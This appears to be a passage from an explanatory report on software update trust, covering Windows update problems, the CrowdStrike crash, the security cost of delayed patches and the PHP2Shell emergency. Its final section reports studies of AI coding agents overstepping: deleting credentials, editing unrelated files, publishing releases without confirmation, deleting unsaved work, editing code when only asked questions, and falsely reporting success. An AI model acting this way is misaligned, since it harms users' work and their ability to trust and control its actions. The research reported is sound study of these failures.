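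Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many could not run long enough to download a fix. Administrators had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines often required a recovery key first.

Most customers nevertheless stayed with CrowdStrike. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported a gross retention rate of 97%, which means customers who had left over the past year accounted for about 3% of its earlier subscription revenue. This is weak evidence of trust, because many customers had contracts that had not expired, CrowdStrike offered generous terms to those who stayed, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and expensive.

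CrowdStrike promised to release Rapid Response Content in stages, test it more thoroughly, and let customers choose when and where to install it. Customers who use this control to delay updates will get some protection later than others. The right delay depends on whether a new attack or a faulty file is more likely to reach them first.

### Windows 11 in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft faced complaints about both faulty and unwanted changes in the next two years. In January 2025, a Windows 10 user asked on Microsoft's help site how to close a full-screen page promoting Windows 11 (*How do I close a page with no close button*, 2025). The user said the only way out was "Remind me later", and described turning the computer off at the switch or unplugging it, which removed the advertisement but risked losing unsaved work.

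In October 2025, a Windows 11 update stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the recovery environment, the set of tools people use when Windows won't start. The recovery environment is also one of the main ways to undo a bad update, and it was harder to use until Microsoft issued an emergency fix six days later.

*Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (Helm, 2026) reports that an update early in 2026 broke many PCs and had to be recalled twice. At the end of March, Microsoft also had to replace an optional preview update with an emergency release, according to a notice in its *The March 2026 Windows non-security preview update is now available* (2026).

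Helm, an analyst, also criticised Microsoft for adding AI features to Windows. He said every product group had to devote money, engineers and screen space to AI, which he called an "AI tax", and that apps often advertised the results. Microsoft put its AI assistant, Copilot, into simple programs such as Notepad and the Snipping Tool. Helm argued that people mainly wanted Windows to be fast, reliable and unobtrusive.

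Microsoft changed course in March. In Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, promised fewer Copilot entry points, starting with Notepad, the Snipping Tool, Photos and Widgets. He also promised fewer automatic restarts, longer pauses, and the ability to skip updates while setting up a new computer. Davuluri attributed the change to users' feedback, but Helm suggests that the faulty update and weak sales of AI-capable PCs may have prompted it. If so, complaints alone might not have been enough to change Microsoft's plans.

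Microsoft began testing the new update controls in April. The power menu would always offer plain "Restart" and "Shut down", with "Update and restart" and "Update and shut down" as separate choices when an update was waiting, so each label would match what the computer did. A pause button can't explain the company's decisions, though, and in May the head of the testing programme wrote in Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) that testers wanted more transparency, including a better understanding of those decisions.

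*Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (Endicott, 2026) reports that the update of 14 July 2026 lets ordinary users pause updates for up to 35 days at a time and renew the pause without limit. In 2019, Microsoft had let Home users pause for seven days at a time, up to 35 days in total. The 2026 update also added a calendar for choosing the pause and a recovery feature called Point-in-time Restore. Users can now avoid updates for a year, but they must set at least eleven pauses to do so.

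It is unclear how many people use the pause. Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from 31 July, mentions the longer pauses but gives no figures for their use. Few people may know about them, just as few of the Windows 10 users whom Morris and colleagues surveyed had heard of active hours. Even a high figure would be hard to interpret, because someone who pauses updates for an exam week and then resumes has used the control well, but someone who renews the pause every month may have lost trust in updates altogether. To tell them apart, Microsoft would need to publish how often people renew the pause and how many previously blocked updates by other means.

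The July update also created a new conflict with an Intel driver on some Dell computers, which could cause unexpected shutdowns, overheating and battery drain, according to SC Media's *Microsoft pauses Windows 11 update for Dell PCs due to compatibility issues* (2026). Microsoft stopped offering the update to affected machines within three days and worked with Dell on a fix, which it expected within days. Neither company disclosed how many computers had the problem.

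A hold like this protects people who have never heard of the driver and would not think to pause updates. It also leaves them without that month's fixes until the vendor solves the problem. In May, Microsoft had started a wider effort to improve drivers, and it promised that many of its other improvements would begin reaching all Windows 11 PCs in the autumn.

### Quiet updates leave no case reports

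These five cases come from a much larger number of updates. Microsoft released at least 132 monthly rounds of Windows updates from August 2015 to July 2026. Updates that cause no trouble rarely get written about, so someone who estimated the risk from news coverage alone would greatly overestimate it.

Reports about users have the same problem. The PCWorld writer heard more from readers about the upgrade in one week than about everything else in his career. Some people clearly felt strongly, but contented users had little reason to write to him. If even 1% of the 300 million devices on Windows 10 had been upgraded against their users' wishes, that would have been three million devices, and complaints about them could easily have filled his inbox and the Windows forums.

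These accounts can also leave out people who reacted strongly, such as someone who disabled updates in 2016 and never mentioned it online. A person whose sound stopped working may have bought new speakers without suspecting the driver. The cases therefore show that each kind of reaction occurs, but not how common it is.

Vendors could measure how a faulty update affects later updating better than outsiders could. When a vendor releases an update gradually and stops after finding a fault, some computers receive the faulty version and others don't. If the vendor had chosen the early computers at random, it could compare how quickly the two groups installed later updates. The October 2018 release would not give a fair comparison, because the people who got it early had chosen to check for updates and probably differed from other users.

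### How much protection each workaround gives up

Even without counts, the cases show that some workarounds remove far more protection than others. The table lists them roughly from least to most protection lost, except for leaving the platform, where the loss depends on the replacement.

| Workaround | What it stops | Protection given up | When protection returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a blocker such as Never10 | The upgrade to a new version | Little, while the old version still receives fixes | It need not lapse during that time |
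| Going back to an older driver | Newer versions of one driver | Later fixes to that driver | When the user installs a newer version |
| Pausing updates | All ordinary updates | Every fix released during the pause | Automatically, if the user does not renew |
| Disabling the update service | All updates through Windows Update | Every later fix | Only when someone turns the service back on |
| Leaving the platform | Everything the old vendor sends | Anything from nothing to a great deal | As soon as the new system receives its own fixes |

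Blockers rank first only if they are as narrow as Never10, which changed two or three of Microsoft's own settings for the user, installed no software of its own, and left security updates running. A blocker that cuts off the update servers would rank with disabling the update service. Users must also trust the blocker's author, since a program that can change how Windows updates itself could do other things to the computer. Even a narrow blocker works only while the vendor supports the old version. In July 2026, nine months after Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10, SC Media reported Lansweeper data showing that about one in six Windows devices still ran it. Not all of their owners had necessarily refused to upgrade, since many older machines don't meet Windows 11's hardware requirements.

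The risk of pausing updates depends on whether the user installs the waiting updates when each pause ends. If someone pauses for 35 days, installs everything and immediately pauses again, a fix released at a random time waits 17.5 days on average and never more than 35. If they keep renewing the pause without installing anything, the computer stays unprotected against each newly patched flaw for as long as the pauses continue.

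Disabling the Windows Update service has the same immediate effect as a pause, but it does not expire. Someone who forgets about a pause gets updates again within 35 days, while someone who forgets about a disabled service may go without them for years. Ghacks' *Windows 10 Home users get automatic app update as well* mentioned disabling the service as a workaround in 2015, when Home users had few official controls, but described it as impractical for most people. In *Don't tell people to turn off Windows Update, just don't*, the security researcher Troy Hunt objects that automatic updating had delivered the fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack almost two months before the attack.

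Users can sometimes leave a platform without losing protection. A person who moves from Windows to a well-maintained version of Linux still gets security fixes, and an electronics designer can replace FTDI's chips with a competitor's. But an organisation that removed CrowdStrike without installing another security program would lose its ability to detect many attacks. Switching also takes time, money and skill, which probably explains why people complain about a vendor more often than they leave it.

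People don't always choose the workaround that gives up the least. In 2016, PCWorld recommended Never10 or GWX Control Panel to readers who wanted to avoid Windows 10, because both tools let security fixes through. But some people had already turned off Windows Update entirely, which they could do from the Control Panel. Microsoft had provided narrower settings, but had put them where few people would look. Making it easier to refuse a single unwanted change might therefore keep some people from turning off all updates.

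The 2026 pause is easier to find and expires by default, but it applies to the whole update. Someone who pauses to avoid one new Copilot button also misses the security fixes in the same update.

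## Measuring the security cost of delayed and blocked updates

People who warn against pausing or blocking updates usually make three claims: attacks succeed more often against computers without the latest fixes, people who distrust updates install them later, and distrust therefore leads to infections. Measurements of real computers support the first claim well and the second only partly. The third is much harder to test because researchers would have to follow the same people from a loss of trust to an attack on their computers.

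### How long computers stay vulnerable

Most Microsoft customers who suffer a breach are breached through a flaw that had a patch available years earlier, according to a Microsoft report cited in *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates*. That alone doesn't show that patching helps. If 90% of all computers lacked an old patch and the patch did nothing, about 90% of the victims would still lack it.

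Decoy computers give more direct evidence. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) cites the Honeynet Project, which put deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet. An older Linux system with flaws that had been public for months could last only a few days before someone broke in.

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, measured how long security flaws stay unpatched on ordinary computers. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word, using five years of data that Symantec's security software collected from 8.4 million Windows machines. For each update, they estimated what share of the vulnerable machines still lacked it after a given number of days, allowing for machines that dropped out of the data. A fix typically took 45 days to reach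 half of the vulnerable machines.

They also looked up when an exploit (a working method of attack) first appeared for 54 of the flaws. On that date, 86% of the affected machines were typically still vulnerable. Symantec's antivirus software had detected 13 of these exploits on real computers, and 12 of them appeared while more than half of the machines were still vulnerable.

These figures measure attackers' opportunities, not infections, since antivirus software or other defences may have stopped an attack. Nappa and colleagues also cite an estimate that attackers use only about 15% of known flaws. A person who delays a fix therefore usually leaves open a flaw that nobody will attack, but cannot know which flaws those are.

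Prompt patching also reduces vulnerability less than one might expect. *Patch Me If You Can* (Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) examined four programs on more than 400,000 Windows machines and separated the effect of users' behaviour from that of vendors'. How vulnerable the machines were depended partly on how promptly users patched and on vendors' efforts to make updating easy, but more on how often new flaws became public and how fast vendors released fixes.

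A user who updates slowly can be safer than one who updates promptly if the slow user's program has fewer flaws. Suppose one program has 24 flaws a year, announced at even intervals, and a prompt user takes 5 days to patch each. That user is vulnerable for 120 days a year. If another program has 3 flaws a year and a slow user takes 20 days to patch each, that user is vulnerable for only 60 days.

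### Do people who distrust updates fall behind?

Symantec's data show when a machine got a fix, but not what its owner thought of updates. Nappa and colleagues had to guess people's occupations from the software they had installed. Machines with security analysts' tools took 18 days to reach the halfway point in patching, and those with programmers' tools took 24, compared with 45 for all users. Experts evidently patch faster, but the data don't show whether they trust vendors more.

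Data from update services have a different gap, because they leave out people who have turned updates off and so don't contact the service. Nappa and colleagues describe one such study, of 300 million Windows Update users, which found that 90% had every earlier patch, compared with fewer than 5% before automatic updating became the default.

*Do or Do Not, There Is No Try* (Forget, Pearman and colleagues, 2016) recorded both attitudes and behaviour, though for few people. The researchers monitored 73 home computers over nine months and interviewed 15 of the owners, who had a median age of 63. Eight were "engaged", meaning they wanted to manage their computer's security themselves. The other seven left it to default settings, relatives or paid technicians.

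Two of the engaged owners, Carl and John (both pseudonyms), distrusted updates because earlier ones had changed or broken things, so they set Windows to ask before installing anything. Carl still installed updates regularly, but John installed only the ones that seemed useful to him and missed several important ones.

Only three of the 15 computers had security software running, current versions of the riskiest programs and no problems with Windows updates. All three belonged to disengaged owners. With so few people, this could be luck. If engagement made no difference, all three owners would be disengaged about 8% of the time. But the result fits what Forget and colleagues saw in the interviews, where people who never touched the settings often kept the automatic updates that others had switched off.

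Disengagement was also risky. Laina had the worst outcome: her computer caught ransomware, a program that locks a person's files so that attackers can demand payment. She left maintenance to her father, whom she described as an IT expert. In the days before the attack, she had been browsing and opening email attachments with outdated versions of Flash and Adobe Reader, and the ransomware usually got in through flaws in such programs. Her unpatched computer probably did lead to the infection, but she had delegated her updates rather than rejected them.

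To show that distrust causes infections, researchers would need to measure people's trust first, then track their updates and infections long enough to see differences. They would also need to control for expertise and risky habits, such as downloading unknown programs, which could affect trust, updates and infections. A panel of 73 computers is too small for this because few of them will be infected in any one year.

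### WannaCry

People who warn against turning off updates often point to the WannaCry attack of 2017. On 14 March, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files over a network. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry began using that flaw to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. *Oil changes, safety recalls, and software patches* compares such fixes to car safety recalls, which people act on sooner than reminders to change the oil.

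Many of the victims were organisations. Britain's National Audit Office reported later in 2017 that most infected devices in the National Health Service ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the fix. The health service's IT body had sent alerts about the fix in March and April. Such delays are common. Greenstein (2024) tracked server software at more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used versions with severe flaws even when secure ones were available. A missing patch does not by itself show distrust, since administrators may be testing the update, waiting for a manager's approval or unable to restart a machine that people need.

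Ordinary delays in updating could also account for many victims among home users. If it typically takes 45 days for half of vulnerable machines to get a fix, many will still be unprotected when an attack comes after 59 days, even if nobody has deliberately blocked updates.

The Windows 10 upgrade campaign had led some people to turn off updates the year before WannaCry, but survey data reported by the security company Tripwire don't show whether people who had blocked the upgrade were among the victims. In the survey, 9.8% of American PC users ran an unpatched version of Windows in the first quarter of 2017, up from 6.8% a year earlier. We would expect this rise if the campaign had put people off updates. However, the survey didn't record why patches were missing, and it ended before WannaCry appeared. To find out whether people who had blocked the upgrade were infected, someone would have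 to match infected computers with records of what their owners had blocked.

The claim also groups together people who faced very different risks. A Windows 7 owner who used Never10 still received the March fix, while one who had switched off Windows Update in 2016 and left it off did not. Someone who delayed all updates for 35 days from 14 March and then installed them would have been protected by 18 April, more than three weeks before the attack.

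### Silent browser updates

Google's Chrome browser shows that a vendor can change people's software frequently without driving them to such measures. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) describes Chrome as the only one of five major browsers whose users could not turn off automatic updates. Chrome checked for a new version every five hours, installed it in the background and switched to it when the user next restarted the browser.

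Browsers tell each website their name and version, so Duebendorfer and Frei could use Google's server logs to see which versions people were running. They counted each browser once a day and measured what share had the newest version 21 days after its release. Internet Explorer didn't report its full version number, which left four browsers:

| Browser | What the user had to do | Share on the newest version after 21 days |
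|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept the update with a click and let the browser restart | 85% |
| Safari | Accept a prompt, often along with other Apple updates | 53% |
| Opera | Download and reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions | 24% |

Claburn (2009), in *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera*, pointed out that working for Google may have biased Duebendorfer. But Nappa and colleagues also found that Chrome was the fastest of their ten programs, with patches reaching half of the vulnerable machines in 15 days. They then took 246 days to reach 90%, which seems to contradict the 97% in the table. Nappa and colleagues explain that their data included copies of Chrome that people had installed but rarely opened, whereas Google's logs covered only browsers in use.

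An earlier study by Duebendorfer, Frei and a colleague concluded that whether people kept their browsers up to date depended mainly on the updater's default settings and ease of use, while warnings and perceived threats made little difference, as The Register (2009) reported. If so, most people who fall behind on updates are not deliberately resisting the vendor, and a vendor can protect them by requiring less effort from them.

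The 97% does not measure approval, since Chrome's users could not turn updates off. They could have switched to another free browser in minutes, though, and Chrome became the most popular browser. Its updates were probably easier to accept than Windows 10 because they interrupted nobody and restarting a browser takes seconds. It probably also helped that Chrome had updated itself since its first release. Reactance theory says people resent losing a freedom, and Chrome's users had never been free to refuse updates.

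Duebendorfer and Frei also looked only at small changes. They left out upgrades from one major version to the next, because those alter more of the interface and meet more resistance. Their results therefore show that silent updating works for minor fixes, but give little evidence of how people would react to a silent redesign. They concede that silent updating takes control away from the user, which some expert users dislike, but argue that people already accept this from websites, whose owners change them all the time without asking.

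### When it pays to wait

Some updates are faulty, so installing every one immediately isn't always best. Beattie and colleagues modelled the choice for system administrators. An administrator should install a patch on the first day *t* when

*F*(*t*) × *R* + *c* ≤ *A*(*t*) × *B*.

Here *F*(*t*) is the chance that a patch is faulty although nobody has reported a problem after *t* days, *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and *c* is the cost of installing it. *A*(*t*) is the chance that leaving the flaw open leads to a break-in, and *B* is the cost of recovering from one. *F* falls as other people try the patch, while *A* rises as attackers learn about the flaw, so the two sides eventually cross.

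To estimate *F*, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Half of the 20 faulty patches were identified within 17.5 days, although one took 500 days. Discoveries slowed noticeably after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those times.

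This advice does not account for how fast attackers move. Beattie and colleagues could not measure *A*, which they said varies too much between organisations, so they based the 10 and 30 days only on the record of faulty patches.

The rule also doesn't generally minimize total expected loss, although Beattie and colleagues say it does. Waiting another day is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from faulty patches by more than it increases the expected loss from break-ins, so the best time to patch depends on how fast the two risks are changing, not on which is larger.

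Their data can still be used to work out when waiting saves time overall. An administrator who always waited 17.5 days would have avoided 10 faulty patches out of 112, or about 9%. If dealing with a faulty patch takes 4 hours, waiting saves an average of 0.36 hours per patch. If dealing with a break-in takes 40 hours, waiting saves time overall only if the chance of a break-in during those 17.5 days is below 0.36/40, or 0.9%.

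Even that is a generous estimate of the benefit of waiting, because a vendor may revise a patch that would have caused most customers no trouble. If waiting avoids only one harmful patch in 1,000, the limit drops to 0.01%. Administrators may also overestimate the danger of patches because they remember bad ones more readily than good ones, as Shostack, one of Beattie's co-authors, remarked.

The model also counts only the administrator's own losses. An organisation that does the same will wait too long to install updates, because a breach can also harm other people. The credit agency Equifax failed to apply a patch in 2017 despite a warning in March, and the resulting breach leaked the data of around 140 million Americans, according to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

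### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Waiting to update makes sense only if attackers need time to develop an exploit. In Nappa and colleagues' data, an exploit typically appeared 19 days after a flaw became public, so someone who waited ten days would often still have patched in time. In October 2026, however, attackers started before a patch was available.

The emergency, known as PHP2Shell, concerned two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Details leaked early, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon later found that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. An administrator who followed the ten-day rule would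 have left a server open to attack for two weeks after that first attempt.

Installing the fix quickly was not simple either. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Some sites went into maintenance mode instead. Beattie and colleagues left this option out of their model, but a site that can go offline for a few hours can avoid both an attack and a hasty installation.

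People who had put off earlier upgrades had a harder time getting a fix. The flaws affected versions of PHP going back to 5.4, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), but the official releases fixed only versions 8.2 to 8.5. Fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 came as source code that administrators would have to compile, and OffSeq listed none for older versions. Someone who stays on an old version to avoid disruption may therefore face a major upgrade during an emergency.

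It is unclear how much damage the attacks did. OffSeq's decoys received suspicious requests from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours, and they could not show whether an attack would have worked. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Even a low number of break-ins would not answer that question, because fast patching may have kept the number low.

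We can't judge from one emergency how fast attackers usually are, and a public web server is a special case because anyone on the internet can send it a request. An attacker often has to get a home user to open a file or visit a page first. Delaying an update for a few days is therefore easier to defend on a laptop than on a web server, and for a new feature than for a fix to a flaw already under attack.

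The PHP flaws were among several that researchers had recently found with AI. If AI makes such discoveries more frequent, Sarabi and colleagues' results suggest that even people who patch promptly will spend more of the year vulnerable. Slow patchers would have more unpatched flaws at any one time.

### Blocking tools and forgotten blocks

People who want to stop an update or repair its effects often search for a program to do it, which exposes them to malicious software. Forget and colleagues found three malicious and six suspicious programs on the computer of Denise, one of their engaged participants, who ran virus checks daily and kept most of her software up to date. Some of the unwanted programs had helpful-sounding names, such as RegCure Pro and Hardware Helper, and the researchers think she may have installed them while trying to fix security or performance problems.

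Denise was looking for repairs, not a way to block updates, so her case is only indirect evidence about fake blockers. But anyone who downloads a blocker has to tell a genuine one from a fake, and Forget and colleagues' participants were poor at this. John judged whether a message was genuine partly by how crisp its logo looked, which a criminal can easily copy. Hailey made the opposite mistake and refused genuine Java updates because she didn't recognise them.

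A block can also outlast the reason for it. Nappa and colleagues describe how someone might turn off automatic updates for one copy of a program and forget about it. The old copy can be dangerous even if the person never opens it. In one test, they used a computer with both a current and an outdated version of Adobe Reader. They wrote a malicious Firefox add-on that replaced a file in the current version with its outdated counterpart, then broke in through a flaw from 2009. The owner would have believed Reader was up to date.

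Users can block updates in many places and later forget that they did. In the survey that Tripwire reported, a typical American PC had programs from 26 vendors, each with its own way of updating.

Emergency measures can linger in the same way. Before the PHP fixes came out, one developer published temporary settings to reduce the risk, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces them. One setting rejected the type of request that websites use to receive files. If a site owner installed the fix but forgot to remove that setting, the site would be safe from the attack, but visitors still couldn't upload files, and the owner might well blame the update.

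## How often AI agents make changes nobody asked for

To estimate how often AI agents overstep, researchers have given them tasks where overstepping is easy and searched records of real work. The estimates range from under 1% of tasks to more than half, largely because researchers counted different things.

### How overeager actions arise

Users rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent has to fill in the gaps, and it sometimes guesses wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this and other causes of trouble in 20,574 real programming sessions. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and it labeled the likely causes.

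An unclear request contributed to 15% of the episodes. In one, a programmer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. In 2%, the agent followed a default habit instead of an instruction. For example, agents added checks on data that had already been checked, although the programmer had asked for minimal code. In 4%, the agent lost track of something from earlier in the session, such as a request to keep a file.

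These causes explain only a minority of the episodes. In 36%, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, which describes the failure but not its cause. In 27%, the cause was unclear. The labels are also rough, since two human experts agreed on the causes for only 65% of a sample.

Training may explain some unrequested changes. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests, rewriting an unrelated file does not lower the score as long as the tests still pass. If such rewrites occasionally help the code pass, training makes them more common.

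Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour working code and finished tasks because these are easier to measure than whether a model respects the limits a user sets. In a statement that Lim and Neo cite, Moonshot similarly speculates that training on long tasks made its Kimi K3 model excessively proactive. Testing this idea would require training two models in the same way, except that only one is penalised for changes outside the task.

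### Tasks with a trap

In a tidy-up test by Qu and colleagues, three of four agents deleted a live system's credentials. The researchers built a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Each task can be completed without overstepping but contains at least one trap, such as a file the agent should leave alone. The researchers ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script on each candidate task, and kept the task only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided.

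This selection makes every task informative, but it also means that every task contains a temptation, which is not true of everyday work. The agents also ran with the permission gate off, so the results show how they behave when nobody can refuse an action.

To test whether agents respect limits that nobody has stated, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 further tasks in two versions, identical except that only one version of the request stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the tasks with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 3.9% of the tasks with the statement and 15.8% of those without it.

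The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% means that 13 of the 76 tasks had a different result without the statement, all in the same direction. If the statement made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of all 13 going the same way would be 2/2<sup>13</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent with a written list of limits can check its actions against the list, while an agent without one has to infer the limits from context. A benchmark that spells out the limits will therefore miss many of the unrequested changes that agents make when they have no such list. The same result gives users a reason to write their limits down.

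The benefit may be much smaller in general. With GLM-4.6, the effect was 17.1 percentage points in the smaller set of tasks but only 2.6 in the full set, which also varied the wording, the number of distracting files and other features. Results in the smaller set were also unstable. With a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Code overstepped in 21.1% of the tasks without the statement in one run and 6.6% in another.

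The program running the model affected how often it overstepped more than the choice of model did. On the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time in Claude Code but 1.1% of the time in OpenHands, an open-source agent that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%, so the lower rate did not come from doing less work, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

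A fixed set of rules classified each run as overeager or not. A human re-examined 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no overeager ones, but about a quarter of the runs they had flagged were false alarms, all from one kind of task.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

A later benchmark from much of the same team gave a higher overall rate and a different ranking. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran four agents with five models each and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 show how much the ranking changed:

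| Agent running Sonnet 4.6 | Earlier benchmark | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

SNARE searches for tasks that make an agent overstep. Like the user in the learning model, it keeps a Beta distribution for each type of task and updates it after every run, but it returns to the types that went wrong instead of avoiding them. For each pairing of agent and model, it spread at least 360 of the 500 runs across 24 kinds of overeager action. It could use the other 140 on the types of task most likely to make the agent overstep. It also added one or two nudges towards overstepping to each task, in the request or in the files.

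Qu and colleagues therefore call 19.51% an elicitation rate, which measures how often their method can provoke the behaviour, not how often everyday tasks go wrong. SNARE also counts more behaviour as overeager than the earlier benchmark did. In both, a run fails if the agent sets off a trap, but in SNARE it also fails if the agent adds or deletes any file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change.

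The broader count may explain part of OpenHands' reversal. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs in real software projects, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or testing it. When OpenHands had to run or test a function, it left behind unrequested files in 14.5% to 78% of runs, depending on the model. Many of these were drafts and test scripts, which SNARE would count.

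Leftover files can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code left them in 79% of those runs but had fairly low rates in SNARE. The two benchmarks by Qu and colleagues also used different versions of some models and configured the agents differently.

How often an agent makes unrequested changes also depends on the task. When Claude Code had to write a function, it left unrequested files in under 5% of runs. Someone who judged it only on writing code would underestimate how much it leaves behind after testing.

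Do and colleagues use eleven strict measures, not all of which concern unrequested changes. Their most alarming figure, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which one agent failed to read files it needed or read files it didn't need, neither of which changes anything. OpenHands changed a function's written description in 59% of the runs in which it only had to supply the code. Some users would object to that, but others would never notice. The study used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may perform differently.

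Do and colleagues also tested two remedies on two agents, smolagents and OpenHands. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, made little difference. The average rate across all eleven measures went from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. When the researchers combined rules with special editing tools and selected both to suit each task, the rates fell to 6.1% for smolagents and 12.3% for OpenHands.

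One of these tools could change only the code inside a single function. OpenHands also kept its ordinary editor, though, and could still make unwanted changes with it. The result supports restricting what an agent can do over advising it to be careful. It is consistent with the test of the statement of authorised scope, which specified what the agent was allowed to do in that task.

### Overreach in real work

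Records of ordinary use give a better idea of how often users meet the problem. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 42,800 records of agents working with programmers at Meta, sampled over five weeks. The model found unrequested changes in 6.62% of the records. The category covers edits to unrelated files, changes that don't match what the user intended and changes that the user had to reverse.

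The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct. At exactly 80%, correct detections would make up 5.3% of the records, but the classifier may also have missed some cases. Opus 4.5, the newer of two Anthropic models, had a somewhat lower rate (5.2%) than Sonnet 4.5 (6.55%).

Meta also built a system that watches the agent and sends it a correction when it misbehaves. In conversations with a single correction, the agent recovered in 88% of the cases where it had ignored instructions or made unrequested changes. The agent counted as recovered if it stopped misbehaving and made progress on the task, even if it didn't undo its changes. A user could therefore still find an unwanted edit afterwards.

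These corrections probably left users with less to fix, but users couldn't see them and so had less evidence of how often the agent departs from its instructions. Someone who later switched to an agent without such a system might trust it too much.

The sessions that Tang and colleagues studied suggest a rate of the same order as Meta's. The agent went beyond the request in 10.20% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 1,640. That is 8 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions had more than one. The comparison is loose because Tang and colleagues counted a change only if the programmer objected to it, while Meta's classifier looked for changes whether or not anyone complained.

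In a larger share of episodes, 38.33%, the agent violated an explicit constraint. Some of these violations were unrequested changes, such as when a programmer asked for a small change to one database column and the agent turned it into a full migration. Others changed nothing, such as when the agent asked for confirmation after the programmer had told it not to. An episode could have more than one label.

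In 90.50% of episodes, the programmer lost only effort and trust, having to check, explain or redirect, and the system was unharmed. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the programmer had not yet saved to the project's history. These severity labels are approximate, since the language model that assigned them agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Tang and colleagues also did not measure how much trust anyone lost.

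Only 1,504 episodes have logs that show how the problem ended. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. The agent corrected itself in 3%, and the programmer took over in the rest. Programmers took over more often after overreach than after any other kind of failure, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to restore.

The method makes self-correction by agents look rare. An episode enters the data only if the programmer objected or corrected the agent, so a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone commented on it would not appear. The data also leave out unwanted edits that the programmer noticed and deleted without comment, so the logs can't show how much checking and repair people do without telling the agent.

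Over time, the number of episodes per message from the programmer fell. Constraint violations and false reports of success made up a growing share of the episodes, while overreach made up a shrinking share. A type of episode can make up a growing share even as it becomes less common. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages and constraint violations fell from 30 to 24, violations would rise from 30% to 40% of episodes.

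Some of the overall decline may also come from a change in how people work. Later months included more sessions with agents that run in a command-line terminal. These sessions had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for agents built into a code editor. Terminal agents often take on larger jobs, so each message covers more work. About 8% of their damaging episodes affected something outside the project, compared with under 2% for editor agents.

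All the programmers had made their logs public, and early adopters are probably overrepresented among them. People working on private company code may give their agents different tasks and may have more to lose from an unwanted change.

### When users only ask questions

Tang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes treated a question as permission to edit. Lim and Neo tested this with a simulated user who only asked questions. They cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway, then had one language model play the user and another take over as the agent for up to three exchanges.

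Kimi K3 made unrequested edits in 31 of the 100 sessions, the most of the three models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a feature was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built the feature and then replied that it was feasible. In another session, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution." It then reasoned further about the design and edited the file.

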